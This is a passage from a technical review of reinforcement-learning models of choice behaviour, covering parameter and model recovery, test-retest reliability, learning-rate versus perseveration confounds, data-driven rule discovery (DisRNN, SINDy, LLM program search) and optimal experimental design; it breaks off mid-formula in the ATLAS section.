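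Hierarchical fitting does not always improve recovery. Schaaf and colleagues also tried a model with an extra parameter for how much the agent updates the arm it did not choose. On the bandit task, the correlation between this parameter's true and recovered values was 0.71 with plain maximum likelihood and about −0.08 with hierarchical fitting. No method recovered the parameter on the reversal task.

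An optimiser may miss the best-fitting parameters. Better optimisation can fix that, but it doesn't narrow the range of parameters that fit the choices about equally well. The convex method of Zhu and colleagues reliably finds the best fit for a relaxed version of the model. On simulated two-armed sessions of 200 trials, it was about as accurate as repeated local searches and slightly less accurate than Bayesian sampling. With the simplest model, its fastest variant, which uses only the previous five trials, took at most a hundredth of a second per session, compared with about 0.4 seconds for local search and 1.4 for sampling. All the methods took longer with more complicated models, and with the most complicated one local search was typically slower than sampling. But recovering α and β from the relaxed solution takes a second, non-convex search. In the most complicated ten-armed case, the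 convex method estimated the parameters less accurately than the other methods did, while the predicted choice probabilities differed much less. Zhu and colleagues infer that several sets of parameters can lead to the same behaviour.

### Why recoverable parameters can be unstable in people

With real subjects, there are no true parameter values to compare with, but researchers can still check whether different methods or sessions give the same estimates. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, fitted the same models to ten decision-making datasets with both a standard search algorithm and a neural network trained to estimate the parameters. The two methods fitted the choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameters. The network's estimates did better on tests of identifiability, robustness and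 agreement between sessions, which is a reason to prefer them, though estimates could pass all these tests even if the model were wrong.

Ballard and McClure found that response times also improved estimates in real data, but that adding priors interfered with the improvement, perhaps because the priors were wrong for those subjects. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a lower learning rate in people with schizophrenia, which earlier analyses of choices alone had missed, even in the same dataset. The joint model also accurately predicted performance in a later test phase held out of the fit, whereas the choice-only model overestimated patients' performance.

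Agreement between sessions is the harder test. Schaaf and colleagues had 69 people perform the bandit and 47 others the reversal task, each twice, five weeks apart. They also simulated two sessions from agents whose parameters stayed the same. These are the correlations between sessions under hierarchical fitting:

| Task and parameter | Simulated agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, inverse temperature | 0.81 | 0.41 |
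| Bandit, learning rate for gains | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Bandit, learning rate for losses | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Reversal, inverse temperature | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Reversal, learning rate for gains | 0.59 | about 0 |
| Reversal, learning rate for losses | 0.83 | 0.56 |

With maximum-likelihood fitting, none of the three correlations for people doing the bandit task exceeded 0.16. The same volunteers' scores on short personality scales had correlations of 0.68 to 0.93 across the five weeks.

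Other studies found similar or slightly better reliability. Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, tested 40 people on a reversal task twice, a week apart. The reliability of the learning rates ranged from 0.16 to 0.59, depending on the fitting method. Witte and colleagues followed 175 people over six weeks. The reliabilities of their exploration parameters were between 0.47 and 0.51 in two tasks, and 0.11 and 0.30 in a third, where each parameter is a difference between two conditions and so contains the noise of both.

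Parameter recovery could not have predicted this, because simulated agents have fixed parameters by construction, while people's parameters may change. In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit, people who reported more stress had higher learning rates for losses, and happier people had lower ones. A subject may also change strategy, for example by ceasing to learn once one option seems good enough. Fitting a single learning rate then gives some average of the two phases, which depends on when the subject switched.

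Reliability also depends on how much people differ from each other. Waltmann and colleagues point out that it is usually measured as the variance between people divided by the total variance, which also includes changes within each person and measurement error. Suppose people's typical learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each person's rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.10. Even if each day's rate were measured perfectly, reliability would be only 0.2. Schaaf and colleagues drew their simulated agents from the spread of fitted values, which estimation noise widens. If real people are more alike than their estimates suggest, the simulated column in the table overstates reliability.

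I think trade-offs between parameters are at least partly responsible, because simpler measures are more reliable. In Witte and colleagues' three tasks, the proportion of trials on which people switched arms had a reliability of 0.56 to 0.69, higher than that of any model parameter. A person's overall tendency to switch can be stable even when it is fitted with a high learning rate in one session and a low inverse temperature in the next.

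Low reliability makes it harder to detect a parameter's correlation with other measures. If a symptom correlates at 0.3 with the stable part of a learning rate, and the learning rate's reliability is 0.21, the expected correlation in the data is 0.14. Detecting that takes over 400 people, instead of the 85 needed for a correlation of 0.3. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that these tasks and models cannot yet support diagnosis of individuals. The tasks and models can still detect a difference between groups if the group averages are far enough apart.

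### Reading a confusion matrix in both directions

In model recovery, the researcher simulates data from each of several candidate models, fits all of them to every simulated dataset and records the winner. Wilson and Collins choose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is twice the total NLL plus a penalty equal to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of trials. The results go into a confusion matrix, with one row for each model that generated the data and one column for each winning model.

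Their example has five candidates: random button-pressing, a noisy rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss, Q-learning, a choice trace that ignores reward, and Q-learning combined with a choice trace. They simulated each one 100 times on the same 1,000-trial bandit. Each row shows how often a given generator wins on its own data. Random button-pressing always won, but the combined model won only 30% of the time, partly because it is penalised for having two more parameters than Q-learning. Over 1,000 trials, its total NLL must be more than 6.9 below Q-learning's for it to win, and a weak choice trace does not lower it that much.

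With real data, researchers know the winner and want to infer the generator, so they need to read down a column. If the five generators are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the winner produced the data is the entry for its own data divided by the sum of its column. Wilson and Collins call the table of these probabilities the inversion matrix. The probability is 97% for the combined model, because almost no data from other generators ended up in its column. It is 54% for random button-pressing, whose column holds all 100 of its own datasets and, working back from the 54%, about 85 of the 400 from the other models.

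A win is therefore most trustworthy when it goes to the model with the worst recovery rate, and it is doubtful when it goes to the model that is always recovered. These figures also depend on how common each model is assumed to be. If only 5% of subjects press buttons at random and the rest divide evenly among the other four models, a win for random pressing is correct about 20% of the time.

The matrix holds only for the parameter values used in the simulations. When Wilson and Collins added 1 to every inverse temperature, which made the simulated agents less noisy, the models became much easier to tell apart.

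### Learning from gains and losses, or repeating choices

Two candidates cause the most trouble in practice, separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors and perseveration, because both can make an agent repeat its choices. With a rate of 0.5 for positive errors and 0.2 for negative ones, the value of an arm that gives a reward half the time hovers around 0.71 instead of 0.5. If the other arm gives a reward equally often but the agent has rarely tried it, its value may still be near its starting point of zero, so the agent keeps choosing the familiar arm. With the two rates swapped, the familiar arm's value hovers around 0.29, and the agent switches more.

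Sugawara and Katahira showed that unequal learning rates and perseveration can each be mistaken for the other. They simulated agents with no perseveration and learning rates of 0.5 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, then fitted a model with one learning rate and a choice trace. The fit showed a false tendency to repeat choices. When the agents instead learned faster from bad surprises, it showed a false tendency to avoid repetition. They also simulated agents with equal learning rates and a real choice trace. Fitting a model with two learning rates and no trace to these agents' choices produced a false bias towards good news.

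The proposed remedy is a hybrid model with both unequal learning rates and perseveration. Fitting it to agents with only one of these features recovered that feature and corrected the false estimate of the other. In the model comparison, the true model came out best in every simulated case except one, a hybrid agent that also saw what the unchosen option would have paid.

The two mechanisms can be separated because they affect choices differently. Perseveration adds the same amount to the tendency to repeat a choice whatever the outcome was, while unequal learning rates make the effect of one outcome depend on the next. For example, an arm might start with a value of 0.5 and have learning rates of 0.5 for rewards and 0.2 for misses. If the second of two trials is a miss, the final value is 0.60 after an earlier reward and 0.32 after an earlier miss, a difference of 0.28. If the second trial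 is a reward, the values are 0.875 and 0.70, a difference of 0.175. With equal learning rates, the two differences would be the same. Detecting this interaction takes a lot of data, so the hybrid model may not separate the mechanisms in every experiment.

Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023) encountered this limit in *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, which compared four models: plain Q-learning, one with two learning rates, one with perseveration, and a full model with both. When the full model generated the data, it won with probability 0.47, and the simpler perseveration model won with probability 0.37. If these two models were equally likely and the perseveration model always won on its own data, a win for the perseveration model would still leave a 27% chance that the full model had generated the data.

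Suzuki and colleagues left the full model out of their main comparison for this reason. This makes the comparison cleaner, but none of the remaining models describes a subject who both perseveres and has unequal learning rates. The researchers did find the same group differences in learning rates when they included the full model.

### The same two rules in people

Sugawara and Katahira then applied the hybrid model to 143 people who performed their task online and saw only the outcomes of their own choices. A model without perseveration gave the familiar result that people learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones. Adding a trace of only the last choice reduced this bias, and extending the trace to earlier choices eliminated it. They also tested for the interaction between outcomes with a separate regression and again found no evidence of unequal learning rates.

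They got a similar result from an older dataset of 20 people, which Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had used as evidence for a bias towards good news. But in a second dataset, from Yael Niv and colleagues, the 16 subjects learned faster from bad surprises, and this difference remained after allowing for perseveration, which was close to zero. That task had options that differed in risk, and it included forced choices, which may weaken the influence of past choices. Unequal learning rates therefore seem to be real in some tasks and an artefact of the model in others.

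Suzuki and colleagues compared 29 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 17 with problem gambling and 34 healthy volunteers. When the task was to win points, the model with two learning rates fitted all three groups best. Both clinical groups had a lower learning rate for bad surprises than the volunteers, and the gamblers also had a higher one for good surprises. When the task was to avoid losing points, the perseveration model fitted best, and the groups did not clearly differ. But perseveration in these models reached back only one choice, and that version failed to remove the false bias in Sugawara and Katahira's data. A longer choice trace might explain some of the difference between the groups.

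### When the true rule is not on the list

A confusion matrix has rows only for the models that researchers thought to simulate. If an agent follows some other model, its data are still assigned to one of the candidates, and the result looks the same as a correct identification. Palminteri and colleagues included perseveration among their candidates, but the model with unequal learning rates fit better. Sugawara and Katahira think this happened because the perseveration model took only the last choice into account. A recovery test restricted to the original list could have identified every candidate correctly without revealing that this form of perseveration was too narrow.

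Leaving a feature out of a model also distorts the estimates of the parameters that are in it. Wilson and Collins simulated Q-learners with a slight preference for one side, then fitted models with and without a term for it. Including the term greatly improved the recovery of both α and β, although the side preference itself was of no scientific interest. Without the term, the model can only account for a consistent lean to one side as learning or noise. They could make this comparison because they had built the preference into the simulation. Nassar and Gold consider unknown omissions the most harmful, because model comparison cannot easily detect them. Wilson and Collins call successful parameter recovery a best case that real data are unlikely ever to match, since the process behind people's choices is probably more complicated than any candidate model.

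Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, describe a case in which leaving working memory out of the model changed a conclusion. In their task, 187 participants of different ages learned the correct response to each of several stimuli. Under a standard reinforcement-learning model, estimated learning rates did not change with age in blocks with three stimuli but rose with age in blocks with five. A larger model that included working memory explained the discrepancy. People could mostly remember the answers for three stimuli, so the "learning rate" in those blocks largely reflected working memory, which did not change with age in this group. The slower, reward-driven learning did speed up with age, and this became visible in blocks with too many stimuli to remember. Simulated reinforcement learners have no working memory, so recovering their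 parameters could not have revealed the mistake.

Eckstein and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a good fit shows people could have used the algorithm, but that infinitely many others would fit equally well. They question two assumptions that researchers often leave unstated: that a parameter isolates a specific mental process, and that it belongs to the person and would come out the same in another task. Their evidence against both includes a study from their own group, *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, in which the same participants performed three learning tasks. eLife's evaluation of the study describes the generalisation between tasks as moderate to little. A person's learning rate in one task did not predict their rate in another, though the amount of noise in their choices carried over better.

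The parameters kept a consistent relationship to features of behaviour across the three tasks. On this view, a fitted learning rate is a reasonable summary of how strongly recent outcomes influence someone's choices in a particular task, but a much weaker guide to the mental process behind that influence. If a flexible network fitted without the list of candidate models predicts held-out choices clearly better than the winning model, the list is missing something, although the gap in prediction doesn't identify what.

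## Discovering the learning rule without a list of candidates

To find out what a list of candidates is missing, researchers have developed methods that search a much larger space of learning rules and return one that a person can read. Many rules fit any finite dataset about equally well, so every such method needs a way to choose among them. A method may restrict the rules it can express, favour simple ones, or do both.

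### How the disentangled RNN works

In an ordinary RNN, each unit's activity can depend on all the others, which spreads the learning rule across the whole network. In the DisRNN of Miller and colleagues, each of five latent variables has its own small network that computes its updates. After each trial, every update network takes in the choice, the reward and the previous values of all five latents. It produces a target u and a weight w, and its latent z moves part of the way to the target:

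new z = (1 − w) × z + w × u

Q-learning is a special case of this formula. If z is the left arm's value, the update network only has to produce u = r and w = α after a left choice, and w = 0 after a right choice. A separate network maps the latents to the probability of the next choice.

So far, nothing stops the network from spreading one value over several latents or letting every latent affect every other. To discourage this, Miller and colleagues pass the numbers through noisy channels called bottlenecks, with one on each latent and one on each of the seven inputs to each update network, 40 in total. A bottleneck takes a number x and outputs a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m × x and variance σ. Training adjusts m and σ along with the network's weights.

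Each bottleneck has a cost on every trial, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the channel's output distribution and a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This works out to:

cost = ½ × [(m × x)² + σ − 1 − ln σ]

If m = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but the output is noise that doesn't depend on x. Miller and colleagues call this a closed bottleneck. Open bottlenecks, which carry useful information, usually end up with m near 1 and σ far below 1. Reducing the noise increases the penalty, which rises from 1.2 per trial at σ = 0.1 to 2.3 at σ = 0.01 when m and x both equal 1.

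Training minimises the sum of two terms:

total loss = NLL of the choices + λ × (sum of all bottleneck costs)

The researcher sets λ. If λ is 0.01, the channel with σ = 0.01 adds 0.023 per trial to the loss. Training keeps the noise that low only if the information the channel carries lowers the average NLL enough to offset this penalty. A larger λ gives a simpler network that predicts less well.

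The researcher reads the graph from which bottlenecks are open. A latent whose own bottleneck is closed carries no information from trial to trial and can be dropped. Each open input to a remaining latent's update network is drawn as an arrow into that latent. A latent's previous value carries over through the update formula even if the network's input for that value is closed.

The graph shows what affects each latent but not how. To find the rule, the researcher fixes the type of trial, such as a rewarded left choice, feeds in a range of old values of the latent and plots the new value against the old one. For a Q-learner with α = 0.3, the plot for the left arm's value after a rewarded left choice is a line with a slope of 0.7 that meets the diagonal at 1. After a right choice, the plot is the diagonal itself, because the left arm's value doesn't change. The choice network reads all the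 open latents without further bottlenecks, so the researcher has to probe it separately to find which ones affect the next choice.

### Recovering Q-learning and the leaky actor-critic

Miller and colleagues trained a DisRNN to predict the choices of a simulated Q-learner with α = 0.3 and β = 3 on a drifting two-armed bandit, using 1,000 sessions of 500 trials each. After training, two of the five latents had open bottlenecks, and the other three stayed close to zero. Both open latents received the choice and the reward. One followed the left arm's Q-value and the other followed the right arm's, and each changed only after the agent chose that arm.

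They repeated the test with the same amount of data from the leaky actor-critic. Two latents again stayed open, but with different connections. One received only the reward and followed the critic's running average V. The other received the choice, the reward and the first latent, and followed the actor's preference Θ. In both tests, networks of the same size recovered the correct graph without any information about either rule, although the two agents' choices can look very similar over short stretches.

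The penalty helps explain why the Q-learner's latents came out as two separate values, which happens to be how the generator's program stores them. Storing their sum and difference instead would take two more open channels, increasing the penalty without improving prediction.

A recovered model can match the agent's graph and still differ in its equations. In the actor-critic, the actor's step shrinks as its preference for the chosen arm grows, so the update to the preference depends on the preference's current value in a way that isn't a simple decay. The open inputs that Miller and colleagues report for this latent don't include the latent itself. The carry-over term can reproduce some of this dependence, but the recovered rule is probably an approximation that works best when the preference is weak. Miller and colleagues judged the match from plots of the latents and their updates, where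 such a small discrepancy would be hard to see.

### Limiting the number of units

Ji-An and colleagues use ordinary recurrent networks with very few units, usually one to four. They train networks of increasing size on one subject's choices and look for the size beyond which adding a unit no longer improves prediction of held-out choices. This size estimates the behaviour's dimensionality, which is the smallest number of summaries of the past needed to predict future choices as well as possible.

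With a single unit, the agent's state amounts to its log-odds of choosing the left arm, L. The researcher plots the change in L against L for each combination of choice and reward. For the forgetting Q-learner with α = 0.2 and β = 5, the change is −0.2 × L after an unrewarded trial and 1 − 0.2 × L after a rewarded left choice. These are parallel straight lines, and the second crosses zero at L = 5, where another reward on the left no longer strengthens the preference. If the lines from a fitted network are curved or have different slopes, a rule of this form can't be right.

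The estimated dimensionality for this agent would be one, although its program stores two values.

To test the method, Ji-An and colleagues simulated reinforcement-learning and Bayesian agents on a reversal task and on a two-stage task, in which each choice leads by chance to one of two states and the state determines the probability of reward. The tiny networks predicted the agents' choices about as well as the models that generated them, even though the networks weren't given the rule. The best network had as many units as the generating model had dynamical variables. But the test compares only predictions, so any observationally equivalent rule would also have passed.

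The tiny networks are more flexible than classical models, so they need more data. On real datasets, they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to predict better than the classical models, and with less data they predicted worse. Animal experiments often have this many trials, but the human tasks that Ji-An and colleagues analysed had 150 to 200 per person.

They reduced the amount of data needed by using knowledge distillation. A large "teacher" network learns from all the subjects together, with a label for who made each choice. A tiny "student" network then learns to match the teacher's choice probabilities for one subject. In a two-stage task with mice, students outperformed the best classical model with 350 trials per subject, while networks trained without a teacher needed 3,000. Students need fewer trials partly because a probability of 73% is much more informative than a single record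 of "left". But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher has missed one animal's peculiarity because the others don't share it, the student is unlikely to recover it.

### Searching for a short equation

Unlike either kind of network, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) returns an equation. Physicists and engineers use this method to find the equations behind measurements. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) applied it to learning from reward in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*. The researcher lists possible terms for the equation. In this study there were about two dozen, including the current estimate Q, the reward r, the trial number t, products such as Q × r, squares, and several terms that decay over time.

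SINDy starts with a regression that uses every term to predict the next estimate. It drops the term whose removal increases the error least, refits, and repeats this until one term is left. Then it works back through these solutions, restoring terms until the next one would reduce the error by less than 5%, and takes the solution it has reached as the equation.

LaFollette and colleagues tested this on three variants of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The basic variant changes Q by αr − αQ on each trial. In another, the learning rate shrinks exponentially with the trial number. The third has separate learning rates for rewards (α+) and misses (α−), which takes one more term:

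change in Q = α+ × r − α− × Q + (α− − α+) × r × Q

They ran 100 simulations of each variant, each with 100 identical agents and 100 trials. The agents made no choices. They watched one source of reward and reported their estimate of its probability after every trial, without any noise. SINDy therefore received as data the very quantity that a bandit task keeps hidden. LaFollette and colleagues counted how often it returned exactly the right terms:

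| Rule | Right terms | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | 64% | reward only (24%), old estimate only (12%) |
| Shrinking learning rate | 99% | unnecessary extra terms |
| Separate rates for rewards and misses | 35% | a single learning rate (50%), reward only (11%) |

They argue that most of these errors are reasonable simplifications, because a learning rate of 1 makes the old estimate irrelevant and two nearly equal rates can be treated as one. But SINDy seems to have simplified more than this. The simulated learning rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if SINDy dropped the old estimate from the equations of a quarter of the basic agents, it must have done so at rates above about 0.76. An agent with a rate of 0.8 still keeps a fifth of its old estimate on every trial.

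In the variant with separate learning rates, only 19% of randomly drawn pairs lie within 0.1 of each other. SINDy returned a single rate in half the simulations, so it must have merged rates up to about 0.3 apart, even if it merged the closest pairs first. The rates of 0.5 and 0.2 that Sugawara and Katahira gave their simulated agents would be on the borderline for merging. The reports contained no noise, so the merging comes from SINDy's preference for short equations. The equations still reproduced the agents' estimates almost perfectly, with a median R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.98, but about two-thirds of them had the wrong terms.

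Another test added noise to the reports and varied the number of trials. Recovery improved with more trials, up to about 50 per agent, and then levelled off. This test set the separate learning rates to 0.8 and 0.2, far enough apart to avoid the problem above.

To use SINDy on choices, a researcher first has to estimate the hidden values. *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior* does this by training an ensemble of RNNs with a small memory to predict the choices, and then uses SINDy to look for equations that describe the memory. The method recovered several known models from simulated choices in a two-armed bandit. A later version, SPICE (*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*), adds assumptions from theory so that it needs less data. It recovered both the structure and the parameters of known reinforcement-learning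 models.

These assumptions fix part of the learning rule in advance. In a tutorial for the software, *Weinhardt et al. 2024 Case Study*, the simulated agents are Q-learners with forgetting and perseveration, and the fitted model combines trainable modules with equations that the researcher specified beforehand. This is a sensible way to reduce the amount of data needed, but only the trainable part of the rule is then recovered from behaviour.

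### Searching among programs

A language model can propose a learning rule as computer code, which removes the need for a fixed list of terms. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) put a language model inside an evolutionary algorithm and applied the method to reward-learning data from three species. In each round, the language model writes new programs based on earlier ones, and the algorithm keeps those that best predict the choices.

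The most detailed recovery tests of this approach come from psychology experiments outside the bandit literature. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built a system called AUTO-PSYCH in which AI agents develop models of human judgement. It starts from several published models and can run new experiments. A critic agent looks for patterns in the data that the best current model fails to reproduce. A theorist agent reads the critic's findings, writes a hypothesis in plain English and turns it into a program with adjustable parameters. The system fits each program and keeps those that predict best. The theorist proposes six models per round, for up to five rounds per experiment.

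Prystawski and colleagues used three tasks, in which people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random, which object a speaker meant, or whether a number belonged to the same set as some examples. For the recovery tests, they removed one published model from the starting set, used it to simulate the participants' answers, and ran the system with the rest. They then compared the models' predictions across all possible stimuli, including those the system had never tried. The best discovered model's predictions were consistently closer to the removed model's than those of the best remaining published model, even after the remaining models had been fitted to all the simulated data.

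The language models' training data probably described the removed models, so the theorist could have reproduced them from memory. Prystawski and colleagues also tested four "alien" models for the coin-flip task that are unlike anything in the literature. One rates a sequence as more random if it has more heads, and another if it has longer runs of the same outcome. Recovery was generally even better for these models, which is good evidence against pure recall. However, they ran each alien model only once, and they suggest that these models may have been easier to find because they are simpler.

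The results only partly carry over to bandits. In all three tasks, the answer depends on what is currently on the screen, so the system had to recover a map from stimuli to answers. It didn't have to find a latent variable that changes from trial to trial, which is the hard part of recovering a learning rule. The score also compares only predictions, so a program could match the generator on every stimulus while computing its answers differently.

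### How far the successes carry over

The four methods differ in what they favour and in what their developers counted as success:

| Method | What it favours | What it returns | What the synthetic tests compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisRNN | few latents with few inputs | a graph and a plot of each update | graph, latents and updates |
| Tiny RNN | very few latents | a dimensionality and plots of changing preference | predictions and dimensionality |
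| SINDy | a short sum of listed terms | an equation | terms of the equation |
| AUTO-PSYCH | a hypothesis that a language model can put into words | a program | predictions on all stimuli |

In nearly every test, the true rule was of a kind that the method is biased towards finding. Q-learning and the actor-critic each need two latents with a few inputs, and the DisRNN's update formula contains the Q-learning update as a special case. The Rescorla–Wagner variants are short sums of terms on SINDy's list, although the listed decay rates only approximate some of the true ones. In the coin-flip task, Prystawski and colleagues instructed the theorist to propose a single mechanism rather than a blend of several, and each alien model had a single mechanism. An agent that combines five weak heuristics would be a much harder test for all of these methods.

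Simulations by Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, show that a method can miss part of the true learning rule when that rule lies outside the space it searches. The simulated animals learned to report which side of a screen showed a stimulus. A standard statistical model of fixed form turned the stimulus into a choice, and a neural network estimated how its weights changed with experience. When the true update depended only on the current trial, the network recovered its main features, and the error shrank as the data grew. When the update also depended on earlier trials, a network without memory missed this dependence entirely, but a recurrent network captured it. Recovery also got much worse when the simulated animals made decisions in a way that the statistical model couldn't express.

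The DisRNN's recovery tests used half a million trials from a single agent whose parameters never changed. Schaaf and colleagues' volunteers did 160 or 250 trials per session, and their parameters may have drifted. Miller and colleagues say the DisRNN probably needs large datasets, and leave open how its performance depends on the amount of data.

More data would not remove the effect of the DisRNN's penalty either, because the penalty grows in step with the number of trials. At λ = 0.01, the channel described earlier must lower the average NLL by 0.023 per trial, however long the record. The BIC's penalty becomes negligible in a large dataset, so with half a million trials, two extra parameters are worth including if they lower the average NLL by 0.00003 per trial. The DisRNN may therefore give a weak but real influence on choice, such as slight perseveration, only a very noisy channel or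 none at all. The number of latents also depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ. For one rat, Miller and colleagues found one, two or three open latents as they lowered λ.

They recommend fitting several copies of the network at several values of λ and inspecting the results, which is a useful check against accidents of training. Liu and colleagues did something similar by refitting their model from different random starting points. The fits predicted choices about equally well but gave somewhat different update rules, though the main features were stable. Features that vary between copies are unreliable, but agreement between copies may only reflect a shared bias toward certain solutions. For the forgetting Q-learner, every copy of a well-trained DisRNN could return the same single leaky preference.

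Each recovery test starts from a known generator, as each row of a confusion matrix does, so the success rate depends on which generators the developer chose. A developer who tested only agents with a single leaky preference would report perfect recovery, while one who tested only the forgetting Q-learner would report that the method always gets the graph wrong, even though the method and its output would be identical in both cases. To estimate how often a given output is correct, developers would need to test many generators, including complicated and redundant ones, and assume how common each kind is in nature.

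I think the recovery tests show that these methods can find structure nobody specified in advance, at least when the structure is simple and the data are plentiful. That makes their output a good source of hypotheses. Miller and colleagues claim no more than this for the DisRNN. They write that there is "no guarantee" that the recovered model matches the mechanisms the brain uses, and that this limitation applies to any method that infers mechanisms from behaviour. In their view, the network produces a simple hypothesis, which a scientist must then weigh against what is known about the animal and may need to test with a new experiment.

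## Choosing experiments that separate the hypotheses

In a bandit task, the experimenter's main tool is the reward schedule, which sets when each arm gives a reward. The schedule shapes the agent's history of choices and rewards, so it largely determines whether two hypotheses about the agent ever predict clearly different choices.

Suppose two Q-learners both have β = 5 and values starting at zero, but one has a learning rate of 0.2 and the other 0.05. The left arm gives a reward on every choice for a while and then stops, and neither agent has tried the right arm yet.

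| History on the left arm | P(left), α = 0.2 | P(left), α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rewards | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 10 rewards | 0.989 | 0.881 |
| 40 rewards | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| 40 rewards, then 5 misses | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 40 rewards, then 10 misses | 0.63 | 0.93 |

After n rewards the arm's value is 1 − (1 − α)^n, which approaches 1 for any learning rate. After four rewards the two agents' choice probabilities differ by 23 percentage points, but after forty the agents behave almost identically. They diverge again when the rewards stop, because each unrewarded choice reduces the arm's value by a fifth for the fast learner and by only a twentieth for the slow one. An informative schedule therefore changes which arm is rewarded before the two agents converge.

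The best time to switch depends on the agents. After ten rewards, learners with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are within half a percentage point of each other, while the pair in the table is still 11 points apart. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* treats this as an optimisation problem for conditioning experiments, in which a signal predicts an outcome with a probability that alternates between two levels. The experimenter optimises the two levels and the time between switches to estimate a learning rate accurately.

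The schedule also affects whether an agent benefits from the mechanism under study. Witte and colleagues calculated which settings of their exploration model would earn the most on each of their tasks. An agent earned more by sometimes trying the arm it was less sure about when rewards kept changing, but not when they were stable, because the best arm was then obvious after very few choices. In their two-armed task, this kind of exploration increased earnings with the rewards they designed but not with a set taken from earlier literature. An experimenter using the older set would have been trying to measure exploration in a task that didn't reward it.

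### Scoring an experiment before running it

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses, on average over the results it might produce:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing the data

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. To estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty, the experimenter simulates each hypothesis on the planned schedule, uses each simulated dataset to update the hypotheses' starting probabilities, and subtracts the average remaining entropy from the starting entropy.

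For the two learners above, a single choice after four rewards has an expected information gain of 0.077 bits. After forty rewards the gain is 0.0007 bits, so it would take more than a hundred such choices to match it. After forty rewards and ten misses, the gain is 0.10 bits.

The gain depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The same formula applies whether that is the identity of the model, one parameter or several parameters at once, but each may call for a different experiment. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a planning task in which people click to reveal rewards hidden in a branching tree. They found that no single tree was best on every measure of how well it supports inference about a planner.

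Some experiments have an expected gain of exactly zero. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) studies the reverse of the bandit problem, in which an observer tries to identify an agent's environment from data collected under a fixed policy. It proves that if two candidate environments assign the same probability to every history the policy can produce, no amount of data changes the odds between them. In the paper's example, one model of a maze stores a cue and the other doesn't. The models differ only in what happens when the agent runs to the end, so a policy that always waits cannot separate them, even though it visits both internal states that store the cue. To separate them, the agent must wait once and then run. A designer who looks only one step ahead can miss such an experiment, because the first step provides no information by itself.

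### Reward probabilities chosen by machine learning

Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, used expected information gain to choose the reward probabilities of a three-armed bandit. They wanted to tell apart three models of how people balance trying new arms against exploiting good ones:

- A win-stay model repeats a rewarded choice, and after a miss picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one.
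- A "sticky" model usually picks the arm with the highest estimated reward and otherwise explores at random, but it also tends to repeat its previous choice, or to avoid it.
- A latent-state model moves between a hidden exploring state and a hidden exploiting state.

These models are easy to simulate, but the probability they assign to a given record of choices is hard to calculate, which makes the gain hard to calculate too. Valentin and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated choices to estimate a lower bound on the gain. A separate optimiser then searched for the reward probabilities that gave the highest estimate.

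The search covered two blocks of 30 trials each. In one block, the best reward probabilities were about 0, 0 and 0.6, and in the other they were 1, 1 and 0. Conventional experiments use much less extreme values. For comparison, Valentin and colleagues drew ten sets of probabilities from a distribution centred on one half, following a well-known earlier study.

The block with two certain winners reveals a tendency to avoid repetition, even though there is little to learn about the arms. An agent that switches from one winning arm to the other loses no reward and can't be reacting to a miss. Random rewards would obscure this tendency. In simulations, these designs identified the generating model considerably more often than conventional ones did. Designs optimised for estimating parameters also used mostly certain rewards and certain misses, and they recovered the parameters better than conventional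 designs did.

### How ATLAS designs an experiment

Valentin and colleagues had to write down their three candidates before the search began. ATLAS, which Éltető and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, takes its candidates from DisRNNs trained on the data collected so far. It starts with two random experiments on an unknown agent, then repeatedly fits models, designs a new experiment, runs it and adds the results to the dataset.

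In the fitting step, ATLAS trains DisRNNs with 32 strengths of the information penalty and four random starting points for each. It scores them by how well they predict held-out experiments. It then draws a small ensemble at random, giving each network this weight:

weight = 1 + exp((L − 0.5) / 0.01)

L is the probability the network typically assigns to a held-out choice, and chance is 0.5. A network with an L of 0.45 has a weight of about 1, one with an L of 0.5 has a weight of 2, and one with an L of 0.55 has a weight of about 149. In early cycles, when most networks predict poorly, the draw is close to random. Later, it strongly favours the networks that predict well.

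The experiment itself is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each trial and a column for each arm. Each entry gives the reward the agent will receive if it chooses that arm on that trial. ATLAS scores a table by how strongly the ensemble's members disagree about it. It simulates each model on the table many times and calculates how probable every model finds the resulting choices. With K models, the score is:

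disagreement = [1 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over all pairs i ≠ j of (ℓii − ℓij)

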